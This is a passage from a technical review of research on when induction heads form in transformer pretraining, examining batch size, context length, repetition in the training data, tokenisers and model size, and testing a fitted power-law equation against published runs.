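If Muşat and colleagues' law held for natural text, emergence would take about a thousand times as long with a context of 2,048 tokens as with one of 64. In Aoyama and colleagues' runs, it took one seventh as many updates with the longer context. Aoyama and colleagues suggest that the results differ because a longer context has three effects, which combine differently in the artificial tasks than in natural text.

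| Effect of a longer context | Influence on emergence | Recall tasks | Natural text |
|---|---|---|---|
| More tokens per update | Earlier | Little or none | Yes |
| More repeated pairs | Steeper rise, perhaps earlier | None, unless added deliberately | Yes |
| Harder retrieval | Later | Yes | Yes |

Doubling the sequence length in pretraining doubles the number of predictions the model learns from. But both recall tasks provide only one prediction per sequence, regardless of length, so extra pairs only add more wrong places to attend to.

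In the basic recall tasks, exactly one earlier position holds the answer, whereas in natural text a longer context usually contains more earlier occurrences of a word. Zucchet and colleagues found that in their simple model, repeating the relevant token r times has about the same effect as dividing the sequence length by r. If the number of useful repetitions grew in proportion to the length of the text, a longer context would not make retrieval harder.

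Natural text also still includes some easy cases when sequences are long. A token can only attend to earlier positions, so the first 64 tokens of a 2,048-token sequence have no more positions to search than those of a 64-token sequence. The recall tasks, however, always test the model at the end of the sequence, where the search is hardest.

This account is plausible and fits Baherwani and colleagues' experiment with cellular automata, in which longer rows lengthened the plateau even though the number of tokens per update stayed the same. But nobody has measured the three effects separately in pretraining. The evidence for the second effect is particularly thin, because in Aoyama and colleagues' test, more repetition made the rise steeper but did not significantly change when it began.

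### A possible reversal at long contexts

If the first two effects level off while retrieval keeps getting harder, lengthening the context should eventually delay emergence. Aoyama and colleagues may have seen this in the series with a batch size of 128 and context lengths from 64 to 4,096, where emergence appears to come later again at the longest contexts.

Batch size may explain why a reversal would appear in this series but not in the one with a batch size of 16. If the critical batch size is around 54 sequences, a batch of 128 already exceeds it, so adding more text to each update would do less to offset the harder retrieval.

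Aoyama and colleagues call their explanation for the reversal "only a plausible account of the observed trend." They say it is unclear whether retrieval difficulty is the cause or whether the reversal would recur in other settings. If the explanation is right, they add, their equation may mainly describe the range in which a longer context still helps.

Part of the paper's explanation, that repetition may level off in long contexts, looks doubtful because the paper's own counts for CC100, the training text, don't show this. When a token recurs in a 64-token sequence, the token after it is the same as before about 7% of the time. This rises to 11% at 512 tokens, 14% at 1,024 and 17% at 2,048, and each doubling adds more than the last. If the reversal is real, the more likely cause is that retrieval gets harder and the gradient estimate has stopped improving.

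The reversal may also be an artefact of the checkpoints. With a batch size of 128, checkpoints 100 million tokens apart are 381 updates apart at a context length of 2,048 and 191 apart at 4,096. A small delay could easily come from the line-fitting. But even a flat curve would contradict the equation, in which every doubling cuts the number of updates by the same fraction.

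## Which properties of the training data matter?

Batch size and context length determine how the training text is divided, but not what it contains. An induction head improves predictions only where a text repeats itself, so the amount and kind of repetition should affect whether induction heads form, and perhaps when. There is much better evidence on whether they form than on when.

### Early evidence from labelled images

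In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) asked why language models learn from examples in a prompt without being trained to. They trained 12-layer transformers on sequences of eight handwritten characters, each followed by its label, and a ninth for the model to label. Each character kept the same label throughout training, so a model could either memorise the labels or find the character earlier in the sequence and copy its label.

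In some sequences, called "bursty", the final character appeared three times among the first eight. Another character also appeared three times, so the model could not simply choose the most common label. The remaining sequences contained random characters. The test for in-context learning used new characters with arbitrary labels, so memorised labels did not help.

Models learned better from context and memorised less well as the share of bursty sequences increased. Raising the number of different characters from 100 to 1,600 had the same effect. Giving each character several possible labels also improved in-context learning.

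A few words are very common and most are rare. Word frequencies roughly follow a Zipfian distribution, in which the second most common word appears half as often as the most common, the third a third as often, and so on. When Chan and colleagues trained models on characters with this distribution, the models memorised the common characters and still learned from context. With a much more even or more skewed distribution, the models lost one of the two abilities.

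Reddy (2024), in *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning*, reproduced these effects in a network with only two attention layers and a small classifier, and traced the in-context learning to an induction head that formed abruptly. One possible explanation is that the network can reduce its loss either by memorising or by learning from context, and whichever it learns first removes most of the remaining loss, so further training does little to develop the other. More repetition within a sequence makes the induction head form sooner, while more characters slow down memorisation. Reddy's network memorised instead of learning from context whenever some of the sequences were not bursty, whereas the larger models of Chan and colleagues could learn from context with a mixture of bursty and non-bursty sequences.

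### Frequency and reliability

Burstiness describes a whole sequence, which makes it too coarse for ordinary text, where only some tokens recur. Aoyama and colleagues replace it with two measures. Frequency is the share of tokens in a sequence that have already appeared in it. Reliability is the share of those repeated tokens that are followed by the same token as before.

In the sequence A B C D E F A B E F, the first six tokens are new and the last four are recurrences.

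| Position | Token | Next token the first time | Next token now | Same? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | A | B | B | yes |
| 8 | B | C | E | no |
| 9 | E | F | F | yes |
| 10 | F | A | none | no |

Four of the ten tokens are recurrences, so the frequency is 0.4. Two of those four are followed by the same token as before, so the reliability is 0.5. Their product is 0.2, the number of repeated pairs per token. Bursty sequences score higher on both measures than sequences of random characters.

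### A boundary across 60 artificial corpora

Aoyama and colleagues generated artificial text so that they could vary the two measures separately. They recorded how often each of 10,000 tokens follows every other token in CC100, then built 64-token sequences by repeatedly drawing the next token from these statistics. The first half of each sequence contained no recurrences. In the second half, they introduced recurrences and repeated pairs at chosen rates. They trained a separate 50-million-parameter model for each of 60 combinations of frequency (0.01 to 0.9) and reliability (0.1 to 0.9).

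The models divided fairly cleanly into those with induction heads and those without. At a frequency of 0.1, heads formed when the reliability was 0.3 or more, but not when it was 0.1 or 0.2. At a reliability of 0.1, they never formed, even at a frequency of 0.9.

Aoyama and colleagues summarised the grid with a curve that predicts the best prefix-matching score at the end of training:

score = σ(4.299 × (0.472 ln f + 1.251 ln r + 2.322)).

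Here f is frequency, r is reliability, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The predictions were typically off by about 0.14. The score is one half when the inner bracket is zero, and solving for r gives the boundary:

r = 0.156 × f^−0.378.

| Frequency | Reliability needed |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.89 |
| 0.03 | 0.59 |
| 0.1 | 0.37 |
| 0.3 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.16 |

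The boundary is approximate. At a frequency of 0.1, it requires a reliability of 0.37, although heads had already formed at 0.3.

The coefficient for reliability is 2.65 times the one for frequency, so a given percentage change in reliability matters more than the same change in frequency. This makes sense because a head that copies after every recurrence is wrong nine times out of ten when reliability is 0.1, however many recurrences there are.

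Aoyama and colleagues support this conclusion by comparing mirror-image settings. Heads form at a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.9, but not the other way round, and they state that both settings produce the same number of repeated pairs. Their published sampling procedure suggests otherwise. When the program completes a repeated pair A B, the B is itself a recurrence and can start another repeated pair. High reliability therefore creates chains of recurrences, and the actual frequency in the second half settles at about

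F = f / (1 − r(1 − f)).

With f = 0.1 and r = 0.9, F is 0.53, and the text contains more than four times as many repeated pairs as with f = 0.9 and r = 0.1. If the boundary is redrawn using these actual frequencies, reliability still matters about twice as much as frequency over most of the range, but not where recurrences are rarest.

### Nine artificial languages

The 60 corpora share the word-to-word statistics of English. In another experiment, Aoyama and colleagues changed these statistics to find out which other properties of language matter. They constructed artificial languages that differed in three ways:

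- whether each token affects which token comes next;
- whether tokens fall into categories, so that members of a category tend to have similar next tokens, as nouns do;
- whether the overall token frequencies are uniform, bell-shaped or Zipfian.

Without dependence between neighbouring tokens, all tokens have the same distribution of next tokens, so categories are impossible. That leaves nine languages, and for each one, models were trained at three settings of frequency and reliability.

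| Language | f = 0.1, r = 0.1 | f = 0.1, r = 0.3 | f = 0.9, r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence, categories and Zipfian frequencies | no heads | heads | heads |
| The five others with dependence | no heads | no heads | heads |
| The three without dependence | no heads | no heads | no heads |

By the prefix-matching score, dependence between neighbouring tokens appears necessary for induction heads to form, and it is sufficient when there is enough reliable repetition. Categories and a Zipfian distribution made a difference only at the middle setting, which is close to the boundary. Only the most language-like of the nine datasets produced induction heads at that setting.

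In the languages without dependence, logit attribution and associative recall both showed copying at the highest level of repetition, even though no head had a high prefix-matching score. Aoyama and colleagues can't explain this, but suggest that the models may have found another way to copy. They also note that forcing repetition makes tokens depend on one another even in these languages. So dependence may be necessary for the usual attention pattern but isn't clearly necessary for copying.

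The experiment also can't separate the effect of dependence from that of predictability, because the languages without dependence were much harder to predict. Their next token had an average uncertainty of 9.5 to 13.3 bits, compared with 6.2 to 6.5 bits in the other languages.

In the 60-model grid, the measures mostly agreed on where induction heads form. But recall accuracy rose more gradually across that boundary than the prefix-matching score did, and some models with strong induction heads still had low recall accuracy.

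### Real text falls below the boundary

The boundary can be tested against the text used to fit the timing equation. In 64-token sequences of CC100, split with GPT-2's tokeniser (the program that divides text into tokens), Aoyama and colleagues measured an average frequency of 0.173 and an average reliability of 0.071. At that frequency, the boundary requires

r = 0.156 × 0.173^−0.378 ≈ 0.30.

The text has less than a quarter of the required reliability, and the fitted curve predicts a prefix-matching score of almost exactly zero. Yet induction heads formed in the models trained on this text at a context length of 64. Even in 2,048-token sequences, the average reliability is 0.17, below the required 0.20.

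Part of the mismatch arises because all the recurrences in the artificial text are in the second half of each sequence, so a frequency setting of 0.17 produces a much lower frequency over the whole sequence. Correcting for this and for the chains of recurrences lowers the required reliability only from 0.30 to about 0.25. No correction to frequency could eliminate the mismatch, because the boundary requires a reliability of at least 0.156 even if every token is a recurrence.

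Vocabulary size doesn't directly explain the gap either. The artificial corpora used 10,000 tokens instead of 50,257. A smaller vocabulary shortened the plateau in the associative recall task of Zucchet and colleagues, so induction heads should have formed more easily in the artificial text. However, reducing the vocabulary also removes many rare tokens, and copying may be most useful for those.

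The most likely explanation is that repetition in real text is uneven. A 64-token sequence of CC100 contains about 11 recurrences. As an invented example, suppose ten of them are common words such as "the", with a different next token each time, and the eleventh is the first part of an unusual surname, with the same next token 80% of the time. The average reliability is 0.07, but a head that ignores the common words and copies only the token that followed the first part of the surname would be right 80% of the time. In the artificial text, every recurrence had the same reliability, so a head could gain nothing by being selective. Aoyama and colleagues leave open whether this uniform rate is a sensible model of natural language.

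Evidence from another corpus supports the idea that a few repetitions matter a great deal. Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026), in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, looked for token pairs that are rare in the corpus overall but recur within the same 4,096-token sequence. These repeats made up only 1.7% of tokens in FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. An earlier study found 6.4%, partly because it used a different corpus and tokeniser.

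In the same study, a standard transformer's loss on rare tokens was 5.8 nats at a token's first mention. When the token appeared again within 511 tokens, the loss was 4.0 nats if the token before it was different and 1.8 nats if it was the same. Repeating the exact pair therefore helped prediction far more than repeating the token alone.

Repetition also varies between sequences. In CC100, the standard deviation of reliability across 64-token sequences is 0.094, larger than the mean of 0.071. A minority of very repetitive sequences might provide much of the training signal for copying, as the bursty sequences did in Chan and colleagues' mixtures.

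The threshold for CC100 seems to lie well below the fitted boundary. At a context length of 32, where induction heads were very weak at best, the average frequency was 0.10 and the average reliability was 0.05. At 64, where induction heads formed, the averages were 0.17 and 0.07. But context length changed too, so these figures don't give a threshold for other text. The boundary is good evidence that both measures matter, but engineers can't use it to predict whether a particular corpus will produce induction heads.

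### Corpora and tokenisers

Frequency and reliability also depend on the training text and the tokeniser. Aoyama and colleagues compared four corpora and three tokenisers. CC100 and FineWeb consist of web pages, while Dolma and The Pile mix web pages with other kinds of text. The table gives frequency and then reliability for 64-token sequences, with each tokeniser's vocabulary size in brackets.

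| Corpus | LLaMA-3 (128,256) | GPT-2 (50,257) | T5 (32,128) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC100 | 0.17, 0.06 | 0.17, 0.07 | 0.19, 0.09 |
| FineWeb | 0.20, 0.14 | 0.21, 0.16 | 0.23, 0.17 |
| Dolma | 0.21, 0.12 | 0.22, 0.14 | 0.23, 0.15 |
| The Pile | 0.27, 0.26 | 0.34, 0.35 | 0.32, 0.29 |

The corpus makes the larger difference. With the same tokeniser, reliability is three to five times as high in The Pile as in CC100, and only The Pile reaches the fitted boundary at this length.

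Smaller vocabularies generally produce more repetition because they split more words into pieces. If a tokeniser splits a surname in two, every later mention of the name repeats the same pair of tokens. Aoyama and colleagues point out that this splitting inflates the number of repeated pairs, and that whole-word tokens might give different results.

The Pile is an exception, because its repetition is highest with GPT-2's tokeniser instead of T5's. Even in sequences of four tokens, its repetition frequency is 0.08 with GPT-2's tokeniser and 0.008 with LLaMA-3's. The likely cause is code, where GPT-2's tokeniser makes each space of indentation a separate token. Strictly, an immediate repeat of the same token shouldn't count, so the GPT-2 figures for The Pile are probably too high.

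These measurements describe the text alone. Aoyama and colleagues did not train their own models on the other three corpora, so the table doesn't show how much earlier or later induction heads would form in models trained on them.

### Does more repetition bring the transition forward?

Repetition in the training data speeds up emergence in associative recall. Zucchet and colleagues tested two kinds. In the first, the key that the model had to look up appeared several times in the same sequence, which made induction heads emerge up to four times as fast. In the second, the model had to look up two of the keys more often than the others across the whole training set, which made emergence up to twice as fast. They tested the models on sequences without either kind of repetition, so the improvement wasn't limited to the repeated examples.

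Repetition within a sequence gives the model more correct places to look. Repetition across sequences works less directly. The model soon learns how to process the tokens it sees most, which gives its attention a useful training signal, and better attention then speeds up learning for all the other tokens. In the simplified one-layer model of Zucchet and colleagues, the length of the plateau is roughly proportional to

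L√d / √(p²d + (1 − p)²),

where L is the sequence length, d is the length of each token's vector, and p is the probability that one particular token occupies the relevant position. With d = 64, raising p from 0 to 0.25 roughly halves the plateau. Frequency and reliability don't capture this effect, because they count repetition only within a sequence.

A model can learn the wrong rule if its training data contains too much repetition. If the key usually appears several times, the model can succeed in training by choosing the most frequent value in the sequence, but this rule fails when each key appears once. In some runs with heavy repetition, accuracy on the test sequences began to improve only late in training.

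The evidence is weaker for natural text. In the repetition test by Aoyama and colleagues, the slope of the rise changed significantly with repetition, but its starting point did not. But with seven runs, a correlation had to be about −0.79 or stronger to be significant, so the test could easily have missed a real effect on timing.

The two studies also date emergence differently, which may account for some of the disagreement. Aoyama and colleagues use the start of the rise, while Zucchet and colleagues use the point at which accuracy reaches 5%. Suppose, hypothetically, that the prefix-matching scores of two models both start to rise from near zero at update 4,000. The score rises by 0.1 per 1,000 updates in the first model and by 0.2 in the second, which was trained with more repetition. If emergence is dated from the start of the rise, it occurs at the same update in both models. If it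 is dated from a score of 0.4, it occurs at update 8,000 in the first model and 6,000 in the second, so repetition appears to bring emergence forward by 2,000 updates.

Whether heads form and when they form are also harder to separate than the two sets of experiments suggest. Aoyama and colleagues stopped training after one billion tokens, so they would have recorded heads that form later as never forming. Some of the failures just below the boundary may therefore be delays, and longer training could move the boundary towards less repetitive text.

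## Does model size change the emergence point?

In the runs used to fit the equation, model size had no detectable effect on when induction heads formed. The data rule out a large effect but not a moderate one. Studies of other abilities have found that larger models tend to acquire them earlier and that some small models never do. These findings could both be right, since they mostly concern different abilities.

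### Adding size to the regression

Before settling on batch size and context length, Aoyama and colleagues fitted an equation with a third input, the number of parameters M:

U = e^α × B^β × C^γ × M^θ.

A negative θ would mean that larger models form induction heads after fewer updates. Using the prefix-matching score, the estimate was −0.003 (95% confidence interval: −0.130 to 0.125). Adding model size to the fit also barely affected predictions of held-out runs, changing R² by 0.003 or less in each of the five groups.

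Even an exponent near zero can correspond to a sizeable effect, because models differ in size by such large factors. Making a model 100 times larger multiplies its emergence point by 100^θ, which is 0.99 at the best estimate and ranges from 0.55 to 1.8 across the interval. The larger model might therefore need anywhere from just over half as many updates to nearly twice as many. For comparison, the fitted equation gives a factor of 0.18 for a hundredfold increase in batch size.

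| Measure | Size exponent θ | 95% interval | Factor for a hundredfold larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix-matching score | −0.003 | −0.130 to 0.125 | 0.55 to 1.8 |
| Logit attribution | −0.007 | −0.137 to 0.123 | 0.53 to 1.8 |
| Recall, accuracy | −0.015 | −0.188 to 0.157 | 0.42 to 2.1 |
| Recall, mean rank | 0.130 | −0.068 to 0.327 | 0.73 to 4.5 |

None of the four exponents differs significantly from zero. The last is the least certain, and its best estimate would mean that capabilities emerge later in larger models.

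### Few large models, and one setting for all of them

Of the 35 models in the fit, 29 are GPT-2 models with at most 350 million parameters. Only four models are larger, all from the Pythia family. The largest model has 6.9 billion parameters, about 140 times as many as the smallest, which has 50 million. The sizes therefore span just over two orders of magnitude, although the paper reports more than three.

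All six Pythia models in the fit share one batch size and one context length, so nobody has checked whether these have the same effect in a model of several billion parameters as in a small one. The shared setting also makes the size coefficient harder to interpret. Pythia's batches are larger than any in the GPT-2 runs, and the benefit of larger batches probably levels off. If it does, the Pythia models would form induction heads later than a power law implies, and the regression could wrongly attribute the delay to model size. This could hide a real tendency for larger models to form induction heads earlier.

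Parameter count also combines several properties. The larger GPT-2 models have more layers than the small ones and more attention heads in each layer. *Linguistic Minimal Pairs Elicit Linguistic Similarity in Large Language Models* (2024) lists the dimensions of the Pythia models. From the 70-million-parameter model to the largest one in the fit, the width of the vectors increases from 512 to 4,096 numbers and the number of layers from 7 to 33, apparently counting the input embeddings as a layer. Depth and width mostly increase together, so the regression can't separate their effects, which could be opposite.

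Adding layers and adding attention heads had opposite effects in one of Baherwani and colleagues' artificial tasks. A one-layer transformer reliably learned the parity rules, but models with 8 or 12 layers had not solved them after 10,000 updates. Adding heads lowered the final loss. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that each head searches for the right pattern separately, so having more heads makes it more likely that one finds it. In the cellular automaton task with many possible tables, extra layers and extra heads both helped.

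### Pythia models change at about the same time

The five Pythia runs that Howe measured cover only a sixfold range of sizes, and all of them changed between the same two checkpoints. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to 2.8 billion parameters. In most of the models it covered, induction heads appeared soon after 2 billion tokens.

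This agreement is less precise than it looks, because the second checkpoint comes after almost twice as many updates as the first. Even if all six Pythia models in the regression changed between those two checkpoints, any exponent from −0.146 to 0.146 would fit the observations, a range slightly wider than the regression's own interval.

Tigges and colleagues also tested Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters on four simple language tasks. In one, the model had to complete "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" so that the second year was later than the first. In another, indirect object identification, it had to name the recipient in a sentence about John giving something to Mary.

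Beyond a certain size, larger models learned no faster. Learning speed stopped improving at about 160 million parameters for the task with years, and at about 70 million for choosing "he" or "she" to match a name. The 70-million-parameter model never learned indirect object identification. Models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters learned it fastest, and the two largest models learned it at about the same rate as the one with 160 million.

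Tigges and colleagues suggest that the models' component heads impose this limit. The heads that copy the recipient's name appeared after 2 to 8 billion tokens, regardless of model size. One possible reason is that models learn the most frequently useful skills first, and all Pythia models were trained on the same text. This pattern suggests that size affects when capabilities emerge only up to a point, which a single exponent for all sizes can't represent.

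### Equal loss, equal ability

Increasing a model's size or training time lowers its loss, so loss may be a better guide to its abilities than either one. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They tested checkpoints on 12 benchmarks and plotted the scores against training loss. The points for all three models fell on the same curves. The points for 28 smaller models, each trained from scratch on 33 to 500 billion tokens, also fell on those curves.

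On eight of the benchmarks, scores improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, which consist of exam questions and mathematical word problems, scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to rise. For the exam questions, the threshold remained when Du and colleagues replaced accuracy with continuous measures.

This means that size makes little difference between models with equal loss. It doesn't mean that size makes no difference to when an ability appears, because larger models reach a given loss after less text. Du and colleagues use this fact to explain the older, scale-based view of emergence, which began with Wei and colleagues in 2022. If every model reads the same amount of text, its loss depends on its size:

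L(M) = L∞ + (M₀ / M)^a,

where L∞ is the loss that no increase in size can remove, and M₀ and a are fitted constants. An ability that needs a loss below η then appears only in models with more than

M₀ × (η − L∞)^(−1/a)

parameters. With more text, smaller models can cross the threshold too. Du and colleagues cite the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model, which outperformed the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on the exam benchmark MMLU because it had more and better training data.

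A loss threshold might also explain why model size matters more for late abilities than for early ones. As an invented example, suppose the loss after D billion tokens is 1.5 + s + 2/√D, where s is 0.5 for a small model and 0.2 for a large one.

| Loss at which the ability appears | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 1.0 billion tokens | 0.76 billion tokens |
| 2.2 | 100 billion tokens | 16 billion tokens |

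Early in training, most of the loss comes from the shortage of text, and the large model is only slightly ahead. Later, the small model's limitations matter more, and it needs six times as much text as the large model to reach the same point.

It is unclear whether this applies to induction heads. Formulas of this type describe finished runs and may fit the first thousand updates poorly. Du and colleagues' checkpoints were about 43 billion tokens apart, so their models had probably formed induction heads long before the first one. Their one clear exception also came early in training, when the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model performed worse than smaller models with the same loss. They suspect that smoothing in the published curves may be responsible.

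### Larger models answer correctly sooner

The most direct evidence that model size changes when capabilities emerge comes from Baherwani and colleagues, who tested Pythia models at five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds per size. On a repeated string of characters, all ten runs succeeded at 160 million parameters and at 410 million, while some smaller models were still failing when training ended. On average, larger models gave their first correct answer earlier in training. Indirect object identification was harder, and most runs near the size of the smallest standard GPT-2 (124 million parameters) never succeeded at it.

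Some of these models may have learned the ability and then lost it. Baherwani and colleagues would have missed such cases because they counted an ability as acquired only if the model's top prediction was correct at the last checkpoint. Small Pythia models do lose abilities. Howe observed the 70-million-parameter model's decline in induction, and van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) found in *PolyPythias* that benchmark accuracy dropped between updates 10,000 and 100,000 at every size except 410 million parameters. The smallest models lost the most.

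Larger models also do better on abilities that appear late. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) reports accuracy on a logical deduction benchmark, in which a model must work out the order of several items. The 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model's accuracy was zero up to update 10,000, 24% at update 50,000 and 50% at the end of training. The 410-million-parameter model peaked at 28% and then fell to 4%.

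*Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) estimates how much individual training examples contribute to a model's learning, and its results also suggest that small models change later in training. Hard-to-predict examples contributed an especially large share in the middle of training in Pythia models with 410 million parameters or more, but only towards the end in the two smallest models. This is a change in how models use training data rather than in a particular ability.

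### Size and the chance of success

Comparing one run at each model size can make a gradual change in the odds of success look like a threshold. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 seeds for each model size. At many sizes, some runs handled the longer numbers well and others failed, with few in between.

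As the models grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success once more than half of the runs succeeded. An engineer who trains only one model at each size might see a jump at almost any point in the range, or none. The distribution of results across runs still had two peaks when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous measure based on loss.

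Models also had to reach a minimum size to succeed at all, though this was well below the size at which most runs succeeded. With eight heads per layer, they needed at least three layers. But in a counting task, widening the network over part of the range of widths lowered average accuracy because fewer runs succeeded.

To test larger models without full training runs, Zhao and colleagues took finished Qwen2.5 models, reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random values, and continued training on news articles mixed with MMLU questions. They did this 80 times for each model and mixture. With 10% MMLU questions, the 0.5-billion-parameter runs split into two groups, one of which failed even to answer in the required format. The 1.5-billion-parameter runs all scored near chance or above. However, the larger models made five passes through the data and the smaller ones made two,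 so size may not explain the whole difference.

These experiments measure whether a model succeeds by the end of training, not when it succeeds. In the addition task, a run can fit its training examples perfectly and still fail on longer numbers. The training loss then provides little pressure to change the model's method, however long the run continues. An induction head, however, directly lowers the training loss whenever text repeats. The failed runs in Zhao and colleagues' experiments are therefore poor evidence that small models form induction heads late.

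### Do the findings conflict?

Studies on both sides of this question use the same training runs, the ten-seed Pythia collection released by van der Wal and colleagues. Baherwani and colleagues found that larger models in the collection learned earlier. Van der Wal and colleagues found that the models began to give non-random answers at around update 1,000, and concluded that core functions emerge at a consistent stage regardless of size or seed. They cite other work that dates the emergence of various mechanisms in Pythia to between 2 and 10 billion tokens. Larger models could learn several times faster than smaller ones and still fall within that range.

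Much of the disagreement probably arises because the studies measured different abilities. An induction head is a general mechanism, and having one doesn't guarantee that a model will answer a particular prompt correctly. Baherwani and colleagues trained four 160-million-parameter models for 5,000 updates with Pythia's settings but different text. None of them solved the repeated-string prompt, although Pythia models have induction heads by update 1,000. Baherwani and colleagues suspect that the change of text was responsible, but small models could also take longer to learn whatever else the prompt requires.

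The choice of measure is a weaker explanation. Size had no significant effect on recall accuracy in Aoyama and colleagues' regression, although that measure also counts only top predictions and so might be expected to show an effect of size even if the start of the mechanism doesn't. Size did affect how fast Tigges and colleagues' models learned indirect object identification, even though they scored that task on a continuous scale.

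The choice of threshold may still matter. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) followed 91 simple tasks in nine models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. The tasks emerged at different times but in a similar order, with copying first and an average rank correlation of 0.81 between models. The order was consistent only when they defined the threshold as a fixed accuracy, not as a share of each model's best score.

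The range of sizes could also matter. Baherwani and colleagues' two smallest models, at 14 and 31 million parameters, are smaller than any model in the regression. If size speeds up learning only until a model is large enough for the task, as Tigges and colleagues' results suggest, then Baherwani and colleagues' study covered more of the range where added size helps than the regression did. For general copying, added size may stop speeding up learning at 50 million parameters or below.

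In Aoyama and colleagues' repeated runs, the seed made little difference to when induction heads appeared, so one run at each model size gives a reasonable estimate of the timing. The point at which a model first answers a prompt correctly varies much more between seeds, so comparing single runs could easily put the sizes in the wrong order.

The most informative comparison would test general copying and specific prompts in the same models. Researchers could train ten seeds at each size, save checkpoints every few updates, and use the same rule to determine when the prefix-matching score rises and when each model first answers correctly on random repeated strings and on Baherwani and colleagues' prompts.

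| Result | Explanation it would support |
|---|---|
| Only the specific prompts come earlier in larger models | Differences in ability |
| Correct answers on random strings also come earlier, but the head's score does not | Differences in measure |
| The advantage of larger models grows with the date, whatever the ability | Early or late timing |
| The advantage disappears in the averages over ten seeds | Chance differences between runs |

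With Pythia's settings, the part on induction heads would need only the first 1,000 of 143,000 updates, or 0.7% of a full run, as long as the learning rate follows the full run's schedule. The public checkpoints at every 1,000 updates may already be close enough together for prompts that models learn later. The new runs would also have to vary depth and width separately, at more than one batch size, to show which aspect of size matters.

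## How far can the fitted equation be trusted?

The equation predicts fairly well when induction heads form in small models trained like those it was fitted to, with a typical error of perhaps a factor of 1.5. In the larger runs that researchers have been able to check, its predictions are too early, in one case by a wide margin. Several of the checks below are new calculations that use the coefficients Aoyama and colleagues published and their averages for the six settings they trained with three seeds.

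### A correlation that a wrong rule can match

The correlation of 0.986 that Aoyama and colleagues report is weak evidence for the fitted equation, because the predicted and observed token counts both contain the factor B × C. For example, suppose a rule predicts that every model forms induction heads after 3,000 updates, whatever its settings. This rule is clearly wrong, since the observed update counts in the six repeated settings differ by a factor of 25. But if we multiply 3,000 by each setting's tokens per update, the results correlate at 0.98 with the observed token counts (on a logarithmic scale), the same as the fitted equation's predictions for these settings.

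Correlation is also unaffected by an error that multiplies every prediction by the same amount. In a February 2026 preprint of the paper, Aoyama and colleagues gave the constant T as 750,000, although their coefficient of 13.26 implies about 574,000. Using 750,000 would make every prediction about 30% too late without changing the correlation.

Predicting updates is a fairer test, because the known factor B × C drops out. On this test, the 3,000-update rule explains none of the variation across the six settings, while the equation explains about 95% of it. The 95% is somewhat inflated, because the fit used one seed from each setting. On runs left out of the fit, the equation's R² was between 0.77 and 0.93. If those runs vary about as much as the six settings do, the typical error is a factor of 1.3 to 1.7.

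### Thirty-five runs, but fewer settings

The scores on left-out runs are Aoyama and colleagues' best evidence that they didn't just fit noise. But many of the 35 runs share a setting, including all six Pythia models. Since model size had no detectable effect on the date, two runs with the same setting are almost repeats. Unless the researchers sorted the runs by setting before dividing them into groups, some of the left-out runs had a near-duplicate in the fit. A stricter test would leave out every run with a given setting, or all of Pythia at once.

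The 50-million-parameter runs varied batch size at a fixed context length, and context length at a fixed batch size. To cover other combinations, the equation assumes that the two effects multiply, so it predicts that doubling the batch size saves 23% of the updates whether the sequences have 64 tokens or 2,048. The runs can barely test this assumption. If larger batches help less when contexts are already long, the equation will fail mainly where both settings are large, which is where developers train most large models.

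The cross also makes the two exponents hard to compare. Among the runs that formed induction heads, an update contained 512 to 32,768 tokens on the context arm and 4,096 to 524,288 on the batch arm. Extra tokens seem to help less once updates are large, so the batch exponent could be smaller than the context exponent even if it didn't matter which setting supplied the extra tokens.

Where the arms meet, doubling the batch size saved more updates than doubling the context length did, the opposite of what the equation predicts. A formula with a single exponent for the product B × C fits the six repeated settings almost as well as one with two exponents (R² of 0.96 compared with 0.97).

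Aoyama and colleagues already have some runs away from the cross, in the series with a batch size of 128 they used to study the final loss. Most of these runs do not appear to be among the 35 in the fit, so comparing their emergence points with the equation would be an easy way to test whether the two effects multiply.

### The exponents depend on the measure

The exponents vary enough between measures to change the equation's predictions substantially. A 32-fold increase in batch size would reduce the number of updates by 72% with the prefix-matching exponent and by 87% with the recall-accuracy exponent. When measured by the mean rank of the correct token, batch size matters slightly more than context length, so it is uncertain even which of their two exponents is larger.

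The equations for different measures also contradict one another when extended far enough. In the paper's runs, recall always improved after the head's own scores did. But the accuracy equation has steeper exponents, so at large enough batch sizes and context lengths it predicts that accuracy will improve before prefix matching does. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, lists batches of 1,024 sequences of 8,192 tokens for the 32-billion-parameter model. For these settings, the accuracy equation gives about 150 updates and the prefix-matching equation about 175. The model would be copying correctly before the heads that do the copying had begun to form, so at least one of the two power laws must break down before that point.

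### Late dates are less precise

Checkpoints are farthest apart after 100 million tokens. According to the equation, induction heads emerge in that range for all batch sizes of 64 and above, which make up half of the batch series.

The gaps between checkpoints are too small to account for the overall effect of batch size. At a context length of 1,024, the estimated emergence point is between the checkpoints at 50 and 60 million tokens for a batch size of 16, and between those at 400 and 500 million tokens for a batch size of 512. Wherever the true emergence points fall within those gaps, the average slope is between −0.34 and −0.45.

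The three-seed repeats are good evidence that the random starting point matters little, but they don't remove this uncertainty, because every run saved its checkpoints on the same schedule.

### The learning rate is missing from the equation

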